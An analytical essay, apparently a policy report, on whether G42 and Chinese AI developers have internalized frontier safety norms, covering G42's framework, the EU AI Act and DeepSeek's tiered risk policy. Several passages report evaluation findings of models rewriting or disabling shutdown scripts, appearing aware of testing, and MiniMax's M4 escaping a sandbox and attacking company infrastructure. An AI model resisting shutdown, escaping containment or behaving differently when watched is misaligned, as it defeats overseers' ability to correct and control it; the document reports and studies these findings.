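- April 2024: Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board.
- May 2024: G42 signed the Seoul commitments.
- February 2025: it published its safety framework.
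- May 2025: the American and Emirati governments announced a huge data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build.
- November 2025: the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to G42.

G42's break with Chinese suppliers is a clear case of inducement. Washington controlled the chips G42 needed, and the company's chief executive said more or less openly that he had been forced to choose. American officials could also check much of what he promised, since it is hard to hide Huawei equipment from an American partner working in the same data centre.

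G42's safety framework also fits the sequence, but the link is weaker. The Commerce Department attached security and reporting requirements to its approval, but its main concern was keeping the chips out of Chinese hands, not whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen. Microsoft's investment came with a binding agreement, backed by both governments, on the secure and responsible development of AI. The agreement may have encouraged G42 to write a framework, but Microsoft announced the agreement in general terms, without mentioning capability thresholds.

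G42 may instead have hoped that a good safety record would make it look like a trustworthy customer. Its motive would then fall between inducement and concern for status, because the audience it hoped to impress could provide chips but had not made them conditional on the framework.

American companies have continued to work with G42. *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (Combs, 2026) reports that G42 joined Nvidia's new alliance in July 2026. In November, Abu Dhabi's state oil company signed an agreement with OpenAI and G42 (Gnana, 2026, *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI*). G42 therefore still has the benefit, and there has been no chance to see what it would do without it.

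### What the framework requires

G42's framework has thresholds for two kinds of dangerous ability. A model reaches the biological threshold if it could help someone with only introductory experience of biology develop a weapon, or help design new weapons that would do substantially more damage. OpenAI's first framework similarly gave an introductory undergraduate biology course as its example of basic training. A model reaches G42's cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks "in a way that could cause critical damage". The passages that METR quotes do not quantify "powerful" or "critical". Magic, a small American developer, was more specific. One of its tests was whether a model would cut an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure by at least a factor of ten.

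G42 has described the framework as broader than it is. It said in its press release, and again in October 2025, that the thresholds also covered risks from autonomous decision-making. But its online summary lists autonomous operation only as a possible addition, and METR found thresholds only for biology and hacking.

G42 first tests its models on benchmarks, some public and some it wrote itself. If a model scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than another developer's model that is definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes its own is too. If these tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability, G42 promises to test more thoroughly, for instance by retraining the model not to refuse requests. It may also test models in Arabic or Hindi if they are meant to work in those languages, a sensible local addition.

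The presumption saves a smaller developer from repeating expensive tests, but it depends on someone else having shown that a stronger model is safe. Showing this becomes harder as the leading models approach dangerous levels of capability, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4. A specialised tool for designing biological molecules might also be dangerous despite scoring badly on benchmarks written for chatbots. G42 acknowledges that there is less research on evaluating such tools and commits to developing measures for them.

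G42 has four levels of protection against misuse and four against theft, and a model's risk determines which levels it needs. If G42 cannot reach the necessary level against misuse, it must restrict the model's deployment. If it cannot reach the necessary level against theft, it must pause further development. The stricter rule for theft could reflect a supplier's influence, since an American supplier worried about China would probably care most about theft. But G42 could also have followed Anthropic, whose policy at the time tied a pause in training to security.

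METR and SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates developers' risk management, helped G42 write its framework. Inducement might explain why G42 wanted a framework, but their advice is enough to explain why it resembles Western ones.

Enforcement is almost entirely internal. The governance board consists of G42's general counsel, its head of technology risk and the two executives who lead its work on responsible AI. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework* (2025) named Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer, as its leader. The board investigates possible breaches and refers serious ones to the company's executives. Because all four members are employees, the promised external reviews matter more than they would if the board had independent directors.

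### Which promises G42 has kept

The main evidence is G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), which appeared in October of that year, eight months after the framework.

| Promise in February 2025 | Record |
|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report | Kept, in October 2025 |
| Share key safety insights and risk assessments in it | Kept in part: it describes procedures at length, but its chapter on testing gives no results for biological weapons or hacking |
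| Have a board oversee frontier models | A committee had this role by October 2025, and also reviewed sensitive uses of AI |
| Commission an external review every year | Still a plan in October 2025, when G42 wrote that it "will conduct" such audits |
| Expand red-teaming and monitoring within a year | Under way in October 2025, four months before the deadline |

G42 did more than a company would if it wanted only the credit for signing. It reported that 92 per cent of its full-time staff had taken a course on AI risks and ethics, and it had set up a repository to track every model it was developing. It also described an anonymous hotline, run by an outside company, for staff to raise concerns. These measures cost money, and employees who run them have some interest in keeping them going.

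But the unfinished work includes what outsiders would need to judge the rest. In its transparency report, G42 names the committee that reviews dangerous models but does not say whether any of its own models has come close to being dangerous. That may be because none has, since its published models are well behind the leading ones. G42 could still have reported this, which would have been reassuring and given away very little. If G42 counts the year from publication, its first external review was due by February 2026.

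G42 does not appear to have revised the framework. METR quoted the same thresholds and the same rule on pausing in March and December 2025, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind issued new versions between those dates. In May 2026 G42's website still offered the document without a version number or any mention of a revision. G42's promise to pause has therefore stayed in place, while Anthropic dropped its own. A company that had absorbed the norm would probably have learned something from fifteen months of testing and changed the text, though a developer with no model near a threshold might reasonably see no need.

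The framework may become harder to follow if G42 builds stronger models. Peng Xiao said in July 2026, on joining Nvidia's alliance, that "frontier open models are essential". But G42's summary mentions open-source release only at the lowest security level, which is for models with no significant security risks. If an open-weight model crossed a threshold, the company would have to choose between releasing it openly and following the framework.

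### Why G42 and not its neighbours?

If access to American chips explains the framework, other Gulf developers that need those chips should have published one too. The Technology Innovation Institute makes the Falcon models, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi, makes the K2 models. Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025, builds data centres and develops Arabic models.

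| Developer | Signed at Seoul | Relies on American chips | Framework on METR's list, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Yes | Yes | No |
| MBZUAI | No | Yes | No |
| Humain | No | Yes | No |

The most useful comparison with G42 is Humain, which had no frontier safety framework. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the same number of chips for both companies, in the same announcement and with similar security conditions, so approval did not depend on having such a framework.

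A defender of the inducement account could reply that the United States had changed what it wanted in return for technology. G42 signed at Seoul and began its framework under President Biden, whose officials took an interest in developers' safety practices, and it published the framework just over two weeks after President Trump took office. Humain was founded during Trump's second term, when Washington cared mainly about sales and about keeping chips from China. This reply is plausible, but it implies that G42 has had little material reason to maintain its framework since early 2025. If so, the transparency report G42 published under Trump is some evidence of another motive, perhaps Microsoft's influence or the interests of the team G42 had hired.

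Ambition to build frontier models does not distinguish G42 from the others either. The Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon 180B was among the largest open-weight models when it came out in September 2023, while G42's best-known models, the Jais series, specialise in Arabic. On that record, the institute had at least as much reason as G42 to write a framework. It has since concentrated on smaller models, which may be why it missed the Seoul deadline, but G42 met the deadline without having a frontier model. Humain has not published a framework either, though its leaders want Saudi Arabia to become the world's third-largest supplier of AI, behind the United States and China.

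G42 had more reason than its neighbours to show that it could be trusted. American politicians had publicly questioned its links to China, and in January 2024 the chair of a congressional committee asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting exports to it. G42 also had Microsoft's president on its board, and Microsoft published its own framework in February 2025, the same month as G42. Both facts fit a looser form of inducement, in which a company under suspicion offers more than anyone has demanded. But this explanation is hard to test because G42 is the only such company in the region.

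### European law as market pressure

The EU can instead withhold access to its customers. Its AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. All of them have duties on documentation and copyright, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers whose models pose a systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

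According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls since 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply. Signatories must write a safety framework and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. They also promise to continue with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, and to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable versions. G42's framework, by comparison, gives no regulator the means to check it.

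The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no Chinese or Gulf developer. The law lets developers show compliance in other ways, so not signing does not amount to defiance. Still, the Chinese and Gulf developers had not used the simplest way to tell European customers that they accepted the rules.

Some of them may not have needed to comply with the strictest rules, which apply to models with systemic risk. The law presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common rule of thumb estimates this total by multiplying the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens (words or parts of words), then by six. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the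 threshold. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens, comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁴. By this estimate, neither model was automatically presumed to pose a systemic risk, though the Commission can designate models below the threshold and newer models may well exceed it.

Developers can also stay out of a market to avoid its rules. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the tendency of companies to follow EU rules worldwide because separate versions of a product would cost too much. Safety testing rules should spread this way, since a developer can hardly test a model for dangerous abilities in Europe alone. But the licence for Tencent's Hunyuan-Large model, released in November 2024, excluded the EU. In January 2025, when Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data, the company replied that it did not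 operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then blocked its chatbot. For companies that earn little in Europe and give their models away, losing the market may cost less than complying.

European rules may spread as a convenient model for companies to copy, even where the threat of losing European customers is too weak to make them comply. G42 includes the AI Act in its staff training and sorts its systems by risk, following the Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template based mainly on a draft of the EU Code, is available in simplified Chinese, so a Chinese developer can start from European requirements without hiring a European lawyer. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 shares some of the Code's wording.

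## Internalization and the signs that would reveal it

A developer that borrows a European template for convenience, or tightens its security to please an American supplier, may keep the practice after the original reason no longer applies. If it does so because it believes the practice is right or takes it for granted, it has internalized the norm. Outsiders cannot observe internalization directly, and a sincere developer can look much like one that is good at pretending.

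### Playing a role and believing in it

Finnemore and Sikkink placed internalization at the end of the norm life cycle, when people conform almost automatically. The most successful norms are therefore the hardest to study, because people seldom explain or defend what they take for granted. Few managers at a pharmaceutical company, for example, would think to justify drug trials. AI safety frameworks are far from that stage, since the companies that invented them still argue about when to halt.

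In a 2005 article on European institutions, the political scientist Jeffrey Checkel distinguished two types of internalization. In Type I, actors learn what others expect of someone in their position and do it, whether or not they agree. In Type II, they accept the norm as right. Actors of both types have stopped weighing rewards and penalties each time they act, unlike the governments in Johnston's account of social influence, which conform to win praise. An engineer who tests every new model for biological risk because release engineers are expected to is an example of Type I, whereas one who would resign if the company dropped the test is an example of Type II.

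If the leading laboratories stopped testing, the role player would have a new example to follow, while the believer would object.

Institutions may change their members' beliefs less than one might expect. In a companion article, Liesbet Hooghe studied senior officials of the European Commission, who spend their careers promoting European integration. She found that their support for it came more from earlier experience in national politics and administration than from their time at the Commission. Similarly, a researcher at a Chinese company may have worried about loss of control since graduate school, in which case the worry is not evidence that a pledge changed anyone's mind.

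Later scholars have questioned whether argument about a norm ever stops. Antje Wiener argues that even people who accept a norm in principle keep disputing what it means whenever they apply it. The ban on torture is an extreme example. The United States ratified the UN convention against torture in 1994 and had made torture abroad a crime, yet in 2002 Justice Department lawyers secretly defined torture so narrowly that interrogators could use waterboarding. Ryder McKeown called this "norm regress" in 2009. The norm still kept some force. Officials went on denying that they tortured anyone, and President Obama ended the interrogation programme when he took office.

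Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann argued in 2020 that disputes over how to apply a norm can strengthen it, whereas disputes over whether it is valid tend to weaken it. A public dispute among Chinese developers over how long to test a model before releasing it would therefore be a better sign of internalization than silence.

### Two laboratories with one framework

Two hypothetical laboratories, Alder and Birch, publish the same framework word for word. Each promises to test whether its models can help make pathogens and to hold back any model that is too dangerous. Only Alder would keep the promise if nobody were watching. As long as regulators, customers and journalists pay attention, both run the tests and occasionally delay a launch.

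A simple inequality helps to locate the difference. Let *c* be the cost of keeping the promise on a given occasion, *a* the value of an audience's approval (or of avoiding its anger), and *v* the weight that a laboratory gives the norm for its own sake. The laboratory keeps its promise when

*a* + *v* > *c*.

For Birch, *v* is zero. Both laboratories comply when what the audience offers (*a*) is larger than what they give up (*c*), so their compliance is not evidence about *v*. They can differ only when *c* exceeds *a*. To infer conviction from restraint, an observer therefore has to estimate what the developer gave up and who was watching. A broken promise does not prove that *v* is zero, since Alder would also break its promise if *c* were high enough. The inequality fits Checkel's role players less well, because they follow the routine without calculating, at least until *c* grows large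 enough for someone senior to notice.

The most direct sign of internalization is restraint that loses a company business. Alder would sometimes weaken or delay a model even when the lost business outweighed the goodwill it gained. It would also do things no audience had asked for, such as testing a model it never planned to release. Birch would have no reason to do this unless it guessed that regulators would soon demand it.

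Staff and budgets support work that outsiders rarely see. Birch and Alder both need people who can write a good report, but Alder also needs people who can find problems and stop a launch because of them.

The remaining signs come from the society around the laboratory. A government that writes a norm into law accepts limits on its own companies, which suggests some commitment. But the law also raises *a* for every developer, so their compliance becomes less informative. Disapproval from local peers is evidence that people share the norm without needing foreign reminders. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly accused it of recklessness and of departing from accepted practice. They were criticising a competitor, but no government had prompted them.

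### What Chinese developers gave up in 2026

Between August and December 2026, five Chinese developers restricted a new model, delayed it or let outsiders test it.

| Model | Safety measure | What the developer gave up | Who was watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu's GLM-5.3 (August) | Extra testing before releasing the weights, the parameters that users download | Two weeks | Chinese officials, Western governments and press |
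| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | Removal of hacking material from training | 9.5 points on a hacking test | Chinese export officials, British and American testers |
| Tencent's Hy4 (November) | Less cybersecurity data, outside tests, an 81-page system card | Some skill at security work, some privacy | Chinese regulators, foreign customers |
| DeepSeek's V4 Pro (August version) | Outside assessment, published in November | A fee and control over the findings | Foreign governments and researchers |
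| MiniMax's M4 (December) | Some abilities reserved for approved Chinese research institutions | Sales of those abilities to anyone else | Chinese officials |

Moonshot's sacrifice is the easiest to measure. Its model had become better at hacking during training, partly from security content in general coding data and partly from security tasks in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier 2026) reports that Moonshot removed this material from both stages and measured the effect. In the test, the model was given source code and a short hint, and had to turn recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel into working attacks. A version trained with the material succeeded in 90.5 per cent of tasks within three attempts, compared with 81 per cent for the released version.

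Maier points out that the released version was still substantially better at this than its predecessor, Kimi K3, so removing the material slowed the ability's growth but did not reverse it. General coding does not seem to have suffered much. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and within a point of Claude Opus 5.5.

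Moonshot also stated the principle that its open-weight releases should not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit rises whenever a closed American model gets better at hacking, whereas a capability threshold is in principle fixed. OpenAI's framework includes a looser version of this idea, letting the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

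Moonshot had good reason to think that governments were paying attention. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that British and American government testers had found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The draft almost certainly came too late to affect the training data. But officials had been discussing export restrictions with AI companies since at least July, and had considered including open-weight models, according to RANE's *China: Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). Because Moonshot releases its weights publicly, it had a strong interest in showing those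 officials that it could be careful.

That step required only a modest sacrifice and had a powerful audience, so Birch might have taken it too. The with-and-without comparison is harder to explain this way. Moonshot was under no evident pressure to publish it, and a company that cared only about appearances would be unlikely to advertise that anyone can download a model that writes working attacks four times out of five.

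Zhipu gave up less. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but withheld the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). It missed its own release date and published the weights on 28 August, after what it called two extra weeks of safety evaluation (IT之家, 2026, *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御*). On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting flaws, the model scored 54.4, up from 24.4 for its predecessor.

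Meanwhile, Zhipu was selling the ability that had caused the delay. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) describes a code-scanning service that uses GLM-5.3 and launched alongside it. According to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), Zhipu and its partners also publicised 2,436 flaws that the model had found in 269 software projects. A short delay that drew attention to a powerful product may not have hurt Zhipu's business overall. The licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service, so it is better suited to restraining large cloud companies than criminals.

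Even so, Zhipu's delay followed the logic of a capability threshold, because evidence of a dangerous ability led to more testing before release. The company had still not published the framework it promised at Seoul, so some of the practice was in place before the policy, the reverse of policy–practice decoupling.

Tencent did more on paper. It launched Hy4 on 4 November and promised the weights and system card within days (Tencent, 2026). *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that the company limited cybersecurity data in training to reduce the risk of cyberattacks and harmful biological research. Thorbecke calls Tencent the first major Chinese AI company to publish a system card with independent evaluations of frontier risks. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the safety firms Alice and Fangcun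 AI tested Hy4 before its release. Their results could therefore have changed the model. The expense hardly matters to a company as rich as Tencent. The greater burden is that readers can now compare every later system card with this one and complain if it is thinner.

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI a fee agreed in advance to assess V4 Pro and had no right to veto the findings, according to the resulting report, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia found that the model's dangerous abilities lagged behind those of the leading open-weight and closed models, and that it could not carry out a complete cyberattack on its own. But in 40 per cent of the relevant tests without external guardrails, the model rewrote scripts meant to shut it down. Guardrails cut this to 12 per cent, though people who download the weights can run the model without them. Attackers who adapted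 their methods to the safeguards lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points on a 100-point scale.

The shutdown figures need some caution because the model often appeared to know it was being tested. The timing is a larger problem for seeing the assessment as restraint, since Concordia published it in late November, more than three months after the release of the version it covers. DeepSeek could also hide less than a closed developer could, because anyone can test an open-weight model. Stan notes that the American research group FAR.AI had already called V4 Pro's safeguards brittle.

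MiniMax held back the most. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that in tests M4 broke published encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken before, escaped from a sandbox (a sealed test environment) and attacked the company's own infrastructure. In response, MiniMax strengthened its internal security. It then restricted some abilities in the public version and said it would offer them only to a limited number of "compliant" research institutions in China. Foreign and Chinese businesses might have paid well for those abilities, but restricting them also matched what Chinese officials seemed to want, so the cost alone is not good evidence that MiniMax acted from conviction.

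### Staff and local critics

There is little evidence about staff. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* says ByteDance has set up a new safety department, and Zhipu reported a safety team of more than ten people. Neither fact shows how much of the work concerns weapons or loss of control, since Chinese companies also need people to keep their chatbots within the political rules.

Local criticism has become more visible. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published the results of 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. The model disabled shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2 per cent when testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Fangcun received no funding or special access from DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) says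 it is unusual for a Chinese group to assess a Chinese model publicly in this way.

This only partly matches the disapproval that internalization would predict. Fangcun also worked for Tencent at about the same time, and a testing firm can attract business by finding faults in another company's model. Fangcun also criticised how a model behaved, whereas the American researchers had accused xAI of breaking a rule they thought every serious developer should follow. The case for internalization would be stronger if engineers at Moonshot or Alibaba publicly criticised a Chinese rival for releasing a model without a safety report.

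### Misuse safeguards improve faster

Concordia AI, which runs a platform that monitors risks from leading models, found in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety on loss of control had stagnated. After launching a new version in July, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Safeguards evidently improved more slowly than the models' abilities grew.

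If Chinese developers had internalized the whole Seoul norm, they should have been working on both problems. The split suggests that they worked harder on the problem that has victims who complain. A bank that loses money to hackers will want to know which model they used, while a model that resists shutdown in a test has not yet harmed anyone. But the split also has a strong technical explanation. A developer can filter out hacking data or train a model to refuse requests, but no laboratory has a reliable way to make a capable agent accept correction. Since Concordia's platform covers frontier models generally, the split may reflect the state of the science more than the priorities of Chinese companies.

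In the autumn tests, both Concordia and Fangcun found DeepSeek's newer models safer than their predecessors. The improvements Fangcun found included cases where users had told the model to allow shutdown. These results cover a single developer, and they are less reliable because the models were aware of being tested.

### Laws and official benchmarks

China still has no comprehensive AI law. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law have each drafted one, and a group at Nanjing University added a shorter "basic law" in April 2026, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. These drafts may have little influence. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that the government had grown cautious about binding rules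 and that many academic debates had little apparent effect on policy. The internet regulator preferred to update the voluntary framework.

Officials have since announced legislation covering an AI system's whole life cycle, which could change this. Until they publish a text, nobody can tell whether it will deal with catastrophic risks or mainly with content and data. The export controls proposed in October are more concrete, but they would restrict what leaves the country and would not by themselves stop a company from using the same hacking tool in China.

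Official benchmarks also give loss of control little attention. The question set behind CAICT's safety benchmark includes "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but ChinAI points out that the update for the first quarter of 2025 reported results only for hallucination. According to Chen, the benchmark that the industry ministry began building in July 2026 will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Its designers plan to test for 31 risks, the same number as in the generative AI standards that Colville criticised, so they may be turning those standards into a test. "Value alignment" could include a model's willingness to accept shutdown, but in Chinese standards it could just as easily mean socialist values.

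Because official requirements are weak, some company behaviour is better evidence of internalization. DeepSeek tested whether V4 Pro would rewrite a shutdown script, although no Chinese benchmark required it to and the state framework that warns about such behaviour is voluntary. It may, however, have expected regulators to ask for such tests soon.

### Fear of hackers, commerce and control

Fear of cyber misuse at home could explain much of the autumn's restraint without any influence from a foreign norm. Chinese banks and power companies also run Linux, and criminals can use a downloadable Chinese model against them as easily as against anyone else. This fear would explain the attention that Moonshot, Zhipu and Tencent gave to hacking, but it is a weaker explanation for the biological tests in the V4 Pro assessment or the tests of whether the model would resist shutdown.

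Fear of attacks at home can be compatible with internalization. People often come to accept a safety rule because they have seen the accident it prevents, and a developer that restricts a model because it fears the consequences has accepted much of the norm's purpose. But narrow self-interest should extend only to domestic harm, so if a Chinese company withheld a model that endangered only foreigners, and no government had pressed it to do so, fear of attacks at home could not be the reason.

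Commercial motives explain Alibaba's behavior better than that of the other companies. Thorbecke reports that Alibaba announced new guardrails for its latest flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed. Alibaba runs a large cloud business, and publishing the weights would let competitors sell access to the same model. It might therefore have kept the model closed anyway, with safety as a respectable justification. The same commercial motive cannot explain why Moonshot and Zhipu released their weights within two weeks of launch, and it does little to explain why MiniMax reserved its most valuable abilities for a few research institutions.

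The party's interest in control better explains MiniMax's policy. According to RANE, officials discussed in July making it an offence under the National Security Law to steal or leak Chinese model technology. A government with this aim would welcome limiting powerful abilities to approved Chinese institutions. In June, Washington had similarly used export controls to block foreigners from Anthropic's strongest models. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech at the World AI Conference found it unclear whether China's possible restrictions came from concern about alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) or from fear of losing technology. MiniMax's policy is consistent with either motive.

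Control explains the V4 Pro assessment less easily. The party gains little from an English-language report that a famous Chinese model sabotages its own off switch, unless it values a reputation for candour more than it has in the past. Checkel's first type seems to fit best here. DeepSeek had watched American laboratories publish outside assessments for years, and Tencent had published one earlier that month. An ambitious developer could reasonably conclude that publishing such assessments was now part of the job, whatever its founders privately thought about loss of control over AI.

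## DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 under each account

DeepSeek's policy is the first detailed safety framework that a leading Chinese developer has published for its own models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI had released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework seventeen months earlier, but they meant it for others to use. Comparing the two texts with each other, and then with European and American ones, gives some idea of what DeepSeek took from abroad and what it could have found in China.

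### The Shanghai framework and its tests

The Shanghai framework rests on what the laboratory's researchers call the AI-45° Law. On a graph of a model's safety against its capability, development should follow the diagonal over the long run, so that neither gets far ahead. This is a recommendation, not a scientific law. Nobody can measure the angle, because there is no common unit for comparing a gain in safety with a gain in coding ability.

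The framework sets red and yellow lines. A red line marks a risk that developers should not tolerate, and a yellow line gives early warning that a model is approaching a red line. The lines create three zones. Developers can release a model in the green zone normally and keep monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, developers should suspend its development or deployment. Chinese companies had left this core if-then structure out of their industry pledge in December 2024.

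The laboratory tested leading models against these lines in July 2025, in seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow zone for hacking or uncontrolled research. Most models reached the yellow zone for persuasion, and some reasoning models reached it for deception or self-replication. The biological and chemical results were the least conclusive, because the researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone.

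*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the assessment in February. The researchers concentrated on five of the seven areas, leaving out collusion and the combined area of biology and chemistry, and paid more attention to agents. One new test examined whether agents drift towards unsafe behaviour as they expand their own memory and tools. The researchers also tried out countermeasures. The update gave Chinese developers a worked example of using thresholds, but the laboratory mostly tested other organisations' models and could not hold back their release.

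### What DeepSeek undertakes to do

DeepSeek's policy sets out when the company would hold back its own models. In 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), a short Chinese news report, the company describes the policy as an internal framework for managing systemic risk. The published version, a twelve-page summary, covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which includes models that copy or improve themselves.

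The journalist 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek judges a model's danger by its abilities, its tendencies, the resources it can use and the setting in which people deploy it. For example, a model that can deceive people but does not tend to is a different case from one that does. DeepSeek therefore plans to test what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and how well the available safeguards work.

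The policy requires one approval for offering a model through DeepSeek's website and API (the interface through which other software uses the model) and another for releasing its weights for anyone to download. The approvals are separate because the filters on DeepSeek's servers are not included with the weights. Before an open release, DeepSeek will test the model in all four areas without those filters. Concordia AI's shutdown tests of V4 Pro had just shown the need for such testing.

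Even so, removing the filters does not reproduce everything an attacker could do. Someone with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. G42 may do this in its own tests, but TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and the Chinese reports mention only the removal of service-level safeguards.

For each risk area, DeepSeek places each candidate in one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and with the frontier models that developers offer only through controlled services.

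| Tier | Position in a risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without filters, consideration of a phased release, committee approval |
| L3 | Level with or above the frontier | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, committee approval |

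A red-line analysis assesses how close the remaining risk comes to a level that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. According to the fullest account of the policy, 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), the company will record several things when it estimates a risk, including severity, likelihood, uncertainty and what the model adds to existing risks, both by itself and cumulatively. If the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), it may pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability. These remedies apply to release, whereas the Seoul signatories also promised not to develop a model in the extreme case.

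DeepSeek also promises to publish a model card with every release. In each card, the company will confirm that it has assessed the model under the policy, name the risks covered, summarise the results and give its reasons for release. Outsiders can easily check whether a card contains these things, but they had no such way to check the general promise of openness in the industry pledge.

程 reports that, as one of the promised safeguards, the licence and acceptable-use terms for open models will cover the hazards named in the policy. But DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which allows use for any purpose. To forbid someone from building a weapon with a downloaded model, the company would have to add terms that the MIT licence does not contain.

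### A threshold that moves

The tiers measure danger by comparison. Suppose that a hacking test gives a higher score to a model that would be more useful to an attacker. Let *s* be the score of DeepSeek's new model, *o* the score of the best open-weight model and *f* the score of the frontier, with *o* below *f*. The model is then

- L1 if *s* < *o*
- L2 if *o* ≤ *s* < *f*
- L3 if *s* ≥ *f*

If the new model scores 60 when the best open model scores 55 and the frontier 80, it is L2, and DeepSeek must carry out a red-line analysis before releasing the weights. If a rival then releases an open model that scores 65, DeepSeek's model becomes L1, and DeepSeek can release it under the ordinary procedure even though it is no less dangerous than before.

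An absolute threshold would not change with the rival's release. If testers had found that a model scoring 58 could guide a novice through a serious attack, and a developer had set its threshold at 58, the model would have crossed that threshold both before and after the release.

The argument for DeepSeek's approach is that criminals can now download the rival's stronger model, so withholding the weaker one would mostly inconvenience researchers and defenders. DeepSeek also compares models area by area, so a model with mediocre overall scores can still be L3 if it is unusually good at, say, designing toxins.

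This argument assumes that attackers can use the stronger model as easily as DeepSeek's. They may not be able to if the stronger model needs a room full of servers and DeepSeek's runs on a single machine. Small improvements can also add up. If developers took turns releasing open models, each three points better than the last, ten releases would raise the best open score from 55 to 85, past the original frontier.

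DeepSeek's red lines are meant to stop this by staying fixed while the tiers move. But the policy requires a red-line analysis only for L2 and L3. If the red line were at 62 and a careless rival had already released a model scoring 65, DeepSeek could classify its next model, at 63, as L1 and release it without the analysis. A careful company might notice the problem from its record of cumulative risk, but an L1 release does not need the committee's approval.

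The comparison with closed models is harder to defend. If DeepSeek's model scores 82 when the frontier is at 80, it is rated L3. If an American laboratory then raises the frontier to 90 with a model available only through its own monitored service, DeepSeek's model drops to L2 and no longer needs a documented safety margin, though attackers still cannot download anything nearly as capable.

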